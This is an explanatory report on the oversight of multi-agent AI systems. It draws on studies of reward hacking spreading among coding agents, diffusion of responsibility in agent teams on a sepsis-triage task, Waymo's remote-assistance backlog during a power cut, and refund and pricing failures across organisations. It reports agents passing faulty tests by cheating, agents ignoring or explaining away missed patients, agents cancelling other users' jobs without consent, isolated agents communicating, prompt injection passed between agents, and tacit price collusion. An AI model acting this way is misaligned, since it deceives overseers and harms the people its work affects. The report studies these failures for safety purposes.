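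A second opinion can still be useful. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a well-known 1986 experiment in which programmers independently wrote the same program. They had coding agents write 48 versions and ran each on a million random inputs. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance, and many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous passages in the specification. Even so, voting among three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Clarifying the ambiguous passages might help a coordinator more than adding a fourth version.

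Agreement among models is also a fairly good sign that an answer is correct on many reasoning problems. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues for using it as a check, but describes problems where every model on a panel agreed on a wrong answer. Voting can't reveal a convention that all the models share. In one chemistry problem, for example, all four models gave an energy per mole when the expected answer was per gram.

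### Choosing a second checker

Knowing which companies made two models does little to predict whether their errors will differ. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found that leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as Google's Gemini models shared with each other. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better predictor in how models write. They used a compression program to measure how much structure the texts of 38 models had in common. The pairs that differed most had about half as much shared failure on other tasks as the most similar pairs. Differences in what the texts meant did not predict shared failure. The relationship was modest, though, and doesn't show that choosing a model by its writing style would reduce shared failures.

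*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues for measuring independence on the actual pair of models, because two otherwise unconnected organisations may use the same model. A coordinator could do this by planting known errors and counting how many of the errors that the first checker misses the second also misses. This requires many planted errors, because if the first checker misses 10% of 300, only 30 are left for testing the second.

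A very different model may also be a weaker one. In the study by Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, small open models shared few errors with the leading models. But a majority vote of a mixed panel of 11 models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. The smaller models are probably more useful for flagging doubtful cases than for outvoting better models.

A check also depends on what the checker reads. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that an agent can inherit another's misunderstanding from its code, its reasons or its tests. In the bus report, a checker that receives the finished table will use the same prices, which leave out the battery. A checker that receives only the council's question has to find a price itself and may open a different page. This second kind of check takes more work because it repeats part of what was already done.

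### How one cheat spreads

Agents that read each other's work can also pick up bad behaviour. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments, fixing the design and predictions of each before running it. The experiments used six commercial models and about 20,000 agents, counting each agent once for every round it took part in. About four fifths of the agents ran GPT-5.6 Luna.

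Each agent had to solve a programming problem with several tests, one of which expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests, so an honest agent could either submit correct code that failed the faulty test or stop and report the problem. An agent cheated if it made its program return the wrong answer to pass that test. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

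Seven percent of the agents that worked alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16, with a shared record of the code that each teammate had submitted in the previous round. Software labelled code "accepted" or "rejected" depending on whether it passed the tests. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions that explained how code gets accepted. In later rounds, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

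The models differed a good deal. One accepted cheat in the record raised the share of cheaters from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1, but only from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. It was the only Anthropic model in the experiments. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

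### Why rejecting the cheat did not stop it

Agents can copy a cheat even after somebody has caught it. Vaid showed agents the same cheating code with different labels. They copied it most often when it was labelled accepted, but most of them also copied it when it was labelled rejected. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater.

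In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the cheat stayed in the record, where other agents could read it, and 34% of the agents that saw it there cheated anyway. That is far below 94%, so the reviewer probably helped somewhat, but it is still well above the 7% of agents that cheated alone.

Vaid suggests two reasons why agents copy. Agents may treat an "accepted" label as permission, and they often mentioned the acceptance in their written reasoning. Even rejected code also shows them a method that works. If this second reason matters, removing rejected work from the shared record should reduce copying more than labelling it does, but Vaid leaves that experiment to others.

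Warnings helped most when they came early. When an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team's chat before anyone had accepted the cheat, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the same warning came afterward. Vaid therefore recommends that a system accept code only after it has passed hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before the system accepts the code.

The habit carried over to new work in the same conversation. Given a second problem and an empty record, 70% of agents cheated if they had earlier seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Starting with a fresh context seems to remove most of the effect of a bad example, much as it did with the shop agent's pattern of past concessions.

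### Cheating in networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents were honest, and no code carried a label. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

On the first of two problems, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the round after the first planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. The planted cheat can't account for all of this, because only its six neighbours could see it at first, and they made up about 3% of the 191 agents that Vaid had not planted. A separate experiment suggests another cause, since agents cheated more after seeing honest teammates fail, even if no cheat was in view. When the honest agents in the networks posted warnings, cheating reached 12% instead of 30%.

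Networks that worked on the second problem also had a planted cheater, but no other agent copied it in 3,055 submissions, so the 30% is not a general rate of spread. The difference between problems also complicates comparing the 44% with the 2%, because when a problem tempts many agents to cheat, more of them cheat and more have a cheating neighbour.

### When safety is nobody's task

Vaid's agents broke an explicit rule, but a team can also produce a harmful result when every agent follows its instructions exactly. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found across 12 tasks that teams met business goals better than single agents but behaved less ethically or safely. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause.

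One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and sending a patient home cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people. Even with no unnecessary treatment, the average would be (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445. The agents had to fall short on one goal, and the researchers recorded which. In another task, a program that recommends news articles, a limit on misinformation conflicted with a target for views.

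The experiment compared a single agent doing the whole job with a team in which a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents running the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about 1 point. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, while the others ranged from 12 to 17. A model's behaviour on its own, or in a team on another task, therefore did not predict how a team using it would behave.

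Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because it could be somebody else's job. Psychologists first studied this in bystanders at emergencies. Agents in the teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they often didn't discover that it missed patients. Those that did discover it were also more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to another agent.

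Differences in testing, discovering and fixing accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task but only 16% on the news task, and the 16% could be chance. The researchers assigned the team structures at random but only observed the behaviours, so the 84% doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap. Another Claude model identified the behaviours from the agents' logs, and it may share the agents' blind spots.

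### Which arrangements made teams safer

The researchers then changed how the teams worked. The table gives the average gain over the ordinary team, in percentage points. The score is the share of sepsis cases caught, or the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Arrangement | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| A group chat for all agents | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| A written safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
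| One agent named as safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Safety lead and specification | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| A single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The safety lead was one of the eight coding agents, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. The manager wrote the specification before dividing the work. It seems to have made agents more cautious in their own parts, though it did not make them test more. The most reliable arrangement combined the safety lead and the specification. The group chat helped with some models but not others.

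Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety also did not close the gap on the sepsis task. This fits the diagnosis, because each of the eight agents can still leave a shared duty to the others. On the bus report, the official would do better to make one agent responsible for confirming what every price includes than to remind all three to be careful.

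The two goals conflicted, because catching more sepsis raised the safety score but meant spending more. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's choice as the target because they assume it shows how a well-informed and responsible agent would balance the goals. A hospital might want a different balance.

They also had teams write ten kinds of consulting proposal, some for ethically dubious clients. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams again did worse than a single agent, but teams with an independent ethics lead did better than the single agent. The gaps were smaller with most of the newer models.

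### From laboratory teams to deployed ones

Experiments like these can show what causes a change in behaviour. Vaid could change one label and keep everything else the same, which is hardly possible in a company where agents, tasks and instructions change every week. But the results don't show how often this behaviour occurs in practice. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every problem had a test that no correct program could pass. Srinivasan and colleagues chose goals that no team could meet together, and used only Claude models. Real tests are sometimes wrong and real goals sometimes conflict, but usually not every time. Deployed teams also differ in ways that could make matters better or worse, such as having people who step in and projects that run for months.

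Some evidence comes from less controlled settings. According to tbreak, when Google DeepMind researchers had 100 agents work on mathematical conjectures, cheating arose without anyone planting it and spread while other agents objected. METR reported in August that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI test had communicated with each other in July 2026. Anderson concludes from several cases in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that safety properties often fail to carry over from individual agents to groups. These incidents show that problems can arise without planted cheats, but they are too few to establish how often this happens in deployed teams.

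Checking agents one by one therefore misses faults that arise between them. GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time alone, and a coordinator could not have predicted the 94% from that figure. In the sepsis task, each part of the program could pass its review while the whole program sent sick patients home. A supervising agent also needs to be checked together with the agents it supervises, because it can gradually come to agree with them, as Seymour did with Claudius.

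A coordinator can test the finished product as a whole, and test agents with the same shared record they will have at work. After finding a cheat or a false figure, it also makes sense to check which other agents have read it, since correcting the original doesn't correct their copies. Agents need more testing the more closely they are connected. Those that search separately for software vulnerabilities need less because, as Anthropic notes, one that misses a bug doesn't directly undermine another's work. If connected agents serve different users, there may be nobody who can test the whole group.

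## Robotaxi fleets and their remote assistants

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, operates its entire fleet of driverless taxis, so it can test and change all the cars at once. AI drives the cars, and a small remote staff answers their requests for help, usually within seconds. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, the cars sent so many requests at once that some waited at intersections for a reply.

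### How a car asks for advice

Waymo explained the procedure in a letter of 17 February 2026 to Senator Edward Markey, who was investigating the industry:

1. The driving software meets an ambiguous situation, such as an obstacle in its lane, and sends a request.
2. Waymo's system passes the request to a free assistant who has qualified for that type of question.
3. The assistant answers the question or suggests a path. Assistants can't steer the car.
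4. The software compares the answer with what its sensors show, and uses or rejects it. In one case, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it.
5. The assistant returns to the pool and takes the next request, which may come from any other car.

In the vast majority of cases, according to Waymo, the car resolves its question before anyone replies.

No remote assistant watches a particular car, so an assistant knows nothing about a trip until a question arrives. A developer who gets an approval request from a coding agent usually knows what the agent is working on. Assistants can still answer quickly, probably because most questions are about what the car's cameras show at that moment.

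A separate event response team of the most experienced assistants handles collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing. The team can also prompt a stopped car to move at 2 miles per hour onto the shoulder of a fast road, but by February it had done this only in training.

### Forty-three cars for each assistant

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. Its letter *Advice, not control* (2026) includes the event response team in that count and puts the fleet at 3,000 cars at the time, or about 43 cars for each assistant on duty.

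By the fan-out formula, one person could serve 43 cars if each needed 20 seconds of attention about every 14 minutes and no two needed it at once. The real ratio of cars to assistants varies. Some cars are always parked or charging, which lowers it, and some of the 70 assistants are busy with collisions, which raises it.

Ramirez, in *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*, says the fleet had grown to 4,000 cars by October 2026, with reported plans for 8,000 by the end of the year and 20,000 a year later. With 70 assistants on duty, each would cover about 57 of the 4,000 cars. To keep the February ratio with 20,000 cars, Waymo would need about 470 assistants on duty. Waymo expects to need fewer because requests per mile have been falling.

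### The power cut of December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes these checks as a precaution from the company's early days. Later filings to the California Public Utilities Commission by Waymo (2026) and the city's transport agency (SFMTA, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency*, 2026) give the times.

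- From about noon, some traffic lights were dark, but for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them.
- At about 3 pm, Waymo began calling some cars back because its own sites had lost power.
- At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual level and replies slowed down.
- At 5:14 pm, an ambulance set out and met a stalled Waymo on the way. It arrived 40 minutes late.
- At 5:32 pm, the fire department sent crews to a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo blocked one of the units. A dispatcher who called Waymo about it was still on hold at 5:53.
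- At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and told its cars to park or return.
- Between 6 and 8 pm, the city received most of its reports of stopped cars.

Waymo counted 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the other 60 or so. Many cars must have stopped more than once, although SFCTA, the county transportation authority, wrote of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The count also includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day.

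Waymo's two accounts of the design don't fully agree. In its letter to Markey, Waymo describes the assistant's answer as extra information that a car may request even when it could confidently go ahead. In the filing, it says that a car unsure about a dark traffic light waits until an assistant handles its request. At those lights, the answer in effect gave the car permission to go, so a late answer kept the car stopped. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, called the result an "operational management failure", according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

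Waymo has since added an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so cars there have more context and ask for help less often. At a city hearing in March, it described a new system for deciding which problems to handle first, and more training for the people who answer its emergency hotline.

### Why the average workload misleads

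Suppose that 70 assistants each answer two requests a minute, for a total of 140. If 1,000 cars each send a request every five minutes during a power cut, 200 requests arrive each minute and the queue grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 requests would be waiting, and a new one would wait more than four minutes for an answer.

In practice the queue's growth slows, because a car that is already waiting doesn't send another request. Once 300 cars are waiting, the other 700 send 140 requests a minute, which is as many as the assistants can clear. The queue then stays at about 300 cars, each stopped for a little over two minutes per request.

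Suppose the power cut lasts an hour, and each car asks for help only once every half hour during the rest of the day. Averaged over 24 hours, the cars send about 40 requests a minute, or 29% of what the assistants can handle. Anyone who saw only that average might conclude that Waymo had too many assistants.

*How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019), a mathematical study of remote staffing for autonomous vehicles, found that the size of the batches affects performance more than the average rate of requests does. The average would be a good guide if the cars sent requests at unrelated times. If each of 1,000 cars sent one request an hour at a random moment, about 17 would arrive each minute, and nine assistants could just about keep up. If all 1,000 cars sent their requests at once, the average would be the same, but the last car would wait about seven minutes even with all 70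 assistants working.

Stopped cars can also cause further stops. In pictures from the power cut, some robotaxis were blocking others, and a commentary from Stanford CIS points out that someone might have to free them in a particular order. This is difficult if assistants handle each request separately.

Outsiders can't repeat the calculation with real numbers. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their cars request help, and all seven refused to say, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo considers the figure a trade secret. It also initially withheld the number of stalled cars, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports, but released it three weeks later.

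### A traffic jam with other causes

On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people gathered near the Golden Gate Bridge for fireworks, according to the mayor's statement in Gazetteer SF. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the traffic afterwards. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

Much of this had nothing to do with remote staff, who couldn't have charged a battery or cleared the crowd however quickly they answered. Barmann (2026), in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*, lists several causes of the jam, including more visitors than expected, many of them in their own cars. Uber, which competes with Waymo, blamed Waymo's cars for some of the obstructions, while Waymo blamed extreme congestion.

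SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) describes a line of Waymos that waited behind a disabled Waymo instead of driving around it. Human drivers slowly realised that the line wasn't moving and overtook it. A remote assistant who could see the whole street might have sent the waiting cars around, but the view from each car probably looked like ordinary traffic.

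Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked the state to make companies prove that their cars can cope with large events before deploying them. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) explains that the city has little authority over robotaxis. On 28 July, Lurie also backed a bill by Congressman Kevin Mullin. Pho (2026), in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, reports that the bill's proposed federal standards are meant to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews, driving through active crime scenes or backing up intersections. Rules like these apply whatever the cause, so they would cover both a car with an empty battery and one waiting for a remote assistant's answer, while requiring a minimum number of assistants would help only the waiting car.

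### Distance, local knowledge and emergency access

About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines, and politicians from both parties have objected. Markey, a Democrat, wants the federal road safety agency to investigate remote assistance across the industry, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Business Day reports that Republican Buddy Carter asked for an investigation of the Philippine staff.

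One worry about using assistants abroad is delay: a signal typically takes 250 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and a centre abroad, compared with 150 for a US centre. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but Waymo's assistants don't drive. Their replies take seconds anyway, so an extra tenth of a second matters much less, and it can't explain waits of several minutes in December. A Waymo director told the city's supervisors that the assistants' location "had no implications" for the power cut, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

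The concern that assistants abroad lack local knowledge is more reasonable. Assistants in the Philippines need a Philippine driving licence, not a US one. Waymo says that it trains them in local road rules and leaves the most complex emergencies to the event response team, which is entirely in the US. But an assistant in Michigan may know as little about a street in San Francisco as one in the Philippines. In December, the most useful local fact was that a third of San Francisco had no power, and Waymo could have passed that on to assistants anywhere.

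Markey's office also doubts that cars reliably reject bad advice. US accident investigators found that a Waymo had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant. A car can reject a path that leads towards a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist. It is less able to reject a wrong answer about something it could not interpret confidently itself. Letting cars reject advice therefore probably protects better against collisions than against misread signs or rules.

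The city's complaint about emergency access is the best supported. During the power cut, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The hotline had already failed one afternoon in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls lasting 38 minutes in total without an effective response, and Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text message.

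Waymo apologised and accepted full responsibility for the poor communication in December. It said the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. Since July 2026, California law has required companies to connect emergency crews with a person within 30 seconds. This solves only part of the problem. A fire department official told the supervisors that remote staff sometimes can't move a stalled car even after they answer.

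### More staff, fewer requests or a safe default

In the queue example, Waymo would need 100 assistants instead of 70 just to keep pace with the surge, and the extra 30 would have little to do on an ordinary day. All the cars share one pool of assistants, so staff can move between cities. This helps when only one city has a problem, but a surge there could also delay answers elsewhere. Waymo says it can add assistants as demand rises, but it wouldn't tell the supervisors how many people it had added for emergencies.

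Reducing requests can be cheaper. If the cars in the example asked every ten minutes instead of every five, they would send 100 requests a minute, and 70 assistants could handle them. Waymo reduces requests by marking blacked-out regions, since one piece of information can replace hundreds of separate answers. But some of those requests may have been necessary. Waymo hasn't said how often an assistant's answer at a dark light changed what the car did, so outsiders can't judge how much protection the confirmation checks provided. A marker for power cuts also wouldn't reduce requests in a surge with another cause, such as a flood.

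A safe default determines what the car does when nobody answers. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that its trucks must stay safe without a reply, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars can also pull over if they lose their connection. But by Waymo's account, the trouble in December came from late answers rather than lost connections, and the cars waited by default.

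Waiting at an intersection may be safe for a robotaxi's passengers but less safe for a patient in an ambulance behind it. A better default might be to limit how long the car waits for a remote assistant's answer. After that, the car would cross as it would at any four-way stop if its sensors show a clear path, and otherwise leave the traffic lane. This can still fail when hundreds of cars need somewhere to park.

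Zoox, another robotaxi company, deals with the problem earlier by monitoring how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, making fewer cars available. In the example, staff can answer 140 requests a minute, which is enough for 700 cars, so taking 300 cars off the road would stop the queue from growing. In December, Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after requests began to surge.

These measures work best together. Better information can prevent surges that the company has foreseen, while a time limit and a smaller fleet also help with unforeseen ones. Extra staff are probably most valuable on the emergency hotline, where a fire crew needs to reach a person who can act.

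Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings, whose version of the fan-out formula counts waiting time, thinks the power cut shows a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance. San Francisco has asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet. A useful test for the staff would be a simulated surge in which hundreds of cars need help at once while dispatchers call the hotline.

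### What applies to software agents

Software agents can also need help for the same reason. Suppose a company changes a database password, and 300 agents that use the database stop and ask their coordinator what to do. Answering them one by one would repeat the mistake of December. Software that groups identical questions would let the coordinator answer all 300 at once. A coordinator can also copy Zoox by starting fewer agents while the queue is long, and can decide beforehand what an agent may do if no answer comes.

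People usually take longer to answer software agents, though. Cars do similar tasks, so an assistant can help one after another without learning much about any of them. One agent may be working on a contract, another on a program and a third on a customer complaint, and the coordinator has to recall each task before answering. People in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues needed 16 to 39 seconds for each request, although judging requests was their only task.

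A car can also usually stop, even if the place is inconvenient. A software agent that stops while converting customer records may leave half of them in the old format, though in many other tasks, such as drafting a report, stopping does no harm. An agent can also block others if it stops while holding something they need. At Cursor, an agent that stopped without releasing the shared lock held up all the others, much like a car stopped in the middle of an intersection. A good default for a software agent is therefore to finish or undo its current step, release anything that others need, and then wait.

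Another advantage for Waymo in December was that it could suspend service across the city with one decision and later send every car the same update. The coordinator of 300 agents can do the same if they all belong to one company, but nobody can suspend or update them all at once if they belong to many companies.

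## Rules and technical standards for agents from many organisations

Companies use AI agents for customer service, and some customers are starting to use their own, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues note in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), an analysis for the Australian government. When a customer's agent deals with a company's agent, no coordinator sees the whole exchange, has authority over both agents or can stop them both the way Waymo could stop its cars.

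### One refund and three agents

Suppose a customer paid €80 for a kettle that stopped working after a week and asks a personal agent to get the money back. The personal agent writes to the shop's service agent. The shop's agent asks an agent at the shop's bank to confirm the payment and later to return the money.

| Step | Who can see it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| The customer instructs the personal agent | The customer | The customer |
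| The personal agent sends the claim, with an order number and a photo | The customer and the shop | The customer can withdraw the claim but can't get the data back |
| The shop's agent asks the bank's agent about the payment | The shop and the bank | Nobody, once the bank's agent has answered |
| The shop's agent approves the refund | The shop, and the customer once the agent reports it | The shop, until the bank pays |
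| The bank's agent pays | All three | The bank under its own rules, or the shop if the customer cooperates |

No party can see all five steps, and each can inspect only its own agent's reasoning. Suppose the shop's agent marks the claim "authorised", meaning that the kettle is under guarantee and an employee may look at the claim. The bank's agent takes the word as an order to pay, and €80 leaves the account. Both companies' records show an agent doing its job. Reid and colleagues call this semantic divergence. A fixed message format doesn't prevent it, because two organisations can mean different things by the same entry.

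### What a group loses when everyone has a separate agent

The kettle example is invented, but *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measured a related problem in four simulated settings where users' requests compete for something they share. In one arrangement, a single agent served all the users. In another, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message each other. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings.

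| Setting | What the users share | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research jobs run overnight | A budget of tokens | 64% | 30% |
| Code fixes before a release | Machines that test the code | 92% | 81% |
| Urgent patients at a full clinic | The day's appointments | 84.3% | 70.5% |

The first two scores compare the value of the finished work with that of the best possible plan. The clinic score is the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without the displaced patient losing out. In the fourth setting, groups ordered food or booked trips together, and one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents.

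The causes differed. With the research jobs, many agents did nothing. The share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25% as groups grew from four users to sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents also cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so anyone who measured only total output would have preferred the agents that interfered.

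The group orders failed mostly because of timing. In nearly every run, the agent that placed the order had been sent the special request, but the message was in its context window when it ordered in only 47% to 67% of runs. Paliskara and colleagues repeated the failed runs with a software check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With the check, 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded when repeated, compared with 45.5% without it. Letting only a lead agent place the order hardly helped.

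At the clinic, Opus 5 agents that could not message each other did better than those that could, although they still had shared patient notes to read. Results improved when clearer instructions told the agents to book urgent patients the same day, act on information even if it came from a relative, and finish the booking before the call ended. With these instructions, the separate agents reached 95.3%, more than the single agent reached without them.

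So separate agents don't have to do worse, but someone who controls the setting has to fix the problem by writing instructions for every agent or blocking the order button. Paliskara and colleagues acknowledge that shared workspaces may have no such person. In the refund example, no one can instruct all three agents, and a single agent for everyone is hardly an option either, because the shop won't let the customer's agent decide on refunds. The researchers also designed their scenarios so that requests would conflict, so the gaps are weak evidence of how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use.

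### Failures that cross organisational boundaries

Reid and colleagues sort systems by the minimum shared governance that two interacting agents can rely on. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent, as at Cursor or Waymo. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, such as a marketplace's. Open environments have no common rules, so a company should treat every unknown agent as a possible adversary. The refund falls under federated governance if the customer has an account and the personal agent follows the shop's terms of use. It takes place in an open environment if an unidentified agent writes to the shop's public address.

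Some failures come from actions that one side can't take back. In an example from the analysis, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on servers. Partway through a negotiation lasting several days, someone notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. Within a single company, a manager could cancel the order. Here the supplier has a binding agreement, so the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. A leak of personal data to another organisation is worse, because no dispute process can undo the disclosure.

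Other failures spread from one organisation to the next. An agent may read a web page or message with hidden instructions, follow them, and pass them on to the agents it deals with. A security assessment of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant such instructions. Each affected organisation may notice only a small oddity, such as one unexpected request.

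Agents can also do harm by serving their owners well. Pricing agents told to maximise profit may each learn that cutting prices starts a price war and raising them doesn't, and so settle on high prices without communicating. The best evidence comes from older software. After German petrol stations adopted automatic pricing, margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors.

The evidence is uneven, and much of it comes from simulations, simpler algorithms or security demonstrations. In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that companies rarely connected several agents deliberately, even internally, and that most agents facing customers had narrow tasks and strict limits. Their list of what could go wrong is therefore more a forecast than a record.

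### Oversight saturation

Oversight saturation, another failure on the list, can happen within a single organisation but is harder to deal with when more than one is involved. It occurs when agents act faster and in greater volume than the people overseeing them can follow, and it includes approval fatigue and loss of skill. Reid and colleagues warn that it can go on for a long time before a specific failure gets through, so nobody notices that the oversight has stopped working.

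Their main remedy is to treat reviewers' attention as a limited resource and measure it. An organisation sets a maximum load for each reviewer and tracks the age of the queue, the time spent on each decision and how often reviewers overrule an agent. When the load exceeds the maximum, the system has to slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Reviewers also need the authority to stop an agent and undo its work. The other remedies, such as planting known errors and keeping people in practice, match those of Mitchell and colleagues.

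This works if the organisation controls its own workload. Suppose the shop gets 4,000 claims a day, 2% of them need a person, and a reviewer can check 80 properly in a day, so one reviewer is enough. If personal agents make claiming so easy that the number of claims triples, 240 a day need a person. Pausing the shop's own agents doesn't stop customers' agents from filing claims, so the queue keeps growing. The shop could allow each customer only a few open claims, if it can tell which customer an agent belongs to.

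### What Article 14 requires, and from when

The best-known legal rule on human oversight is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
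- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

The duty does not apply yet. In June 2026 the Council of the EU gave final approval to delaying the rules for high-risk systems, which now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that certain EU safety laws regulate, or if its intended use falls into one of eight areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Refunds for kettles fall outside these areas, so the shop's refund agent would not come under Article 14, even though it decides about the money. The customer's all-purpose assistant might, because under draft guidelines that the European Commission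 published in May 2026, a general-purpose AI system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all the accompanying material. A disclaimer alone is not enough if such uses are foreseeable.

If Article 14 did apply to all three agents, each organisation would have an overseer with a stop button. The shop's overseer would see nothing wrong with the outgoing word "authorised", and the bank's overseer would see what looked like a valid order. Even if the shop's overseer became suspicious, stopping the shop's agent would not stop the bank's. Stopping it might also be unsafe. If the bank had paid but the shop's agent had not yet recorded the refund, the order would still be open and the customer's agent could claim again.

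Gardhouse and colleagues argue that a stop button triggered by software needs conditions specified in advance, which is difficult for agents that work in new situations. Citing *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) by Alan Chan and colleagues, they add that reversal needs a clearly defined safe state to return to, which an irreversible action doesn't leave. They also see a gap between the duties of the provider and those of the deployer (the organisation using the system). The provider must design for oversight and tell the deployer how to carry it out. The deployer must appoint competent people and monitor the system, but in their reading it has no clear duty to put the provider's other measures in place.

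The objection about reversal applies to some steps of the refund more than others. The parties can easily return the money if they agree to, but they can't unsend the photo or the payment details. The larger difficulty is that Article 14 deals with one system and its overseers. Three agents can each be well overseen and still misunderstand one another, and no overseer is responsible for noticing the misunderstanding.

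### Identities, permissions and shared records

Technical proposals are meant to give separate organisations some of the control a single owner already has. They build on each other in roughly the same order as the steps of the refund.

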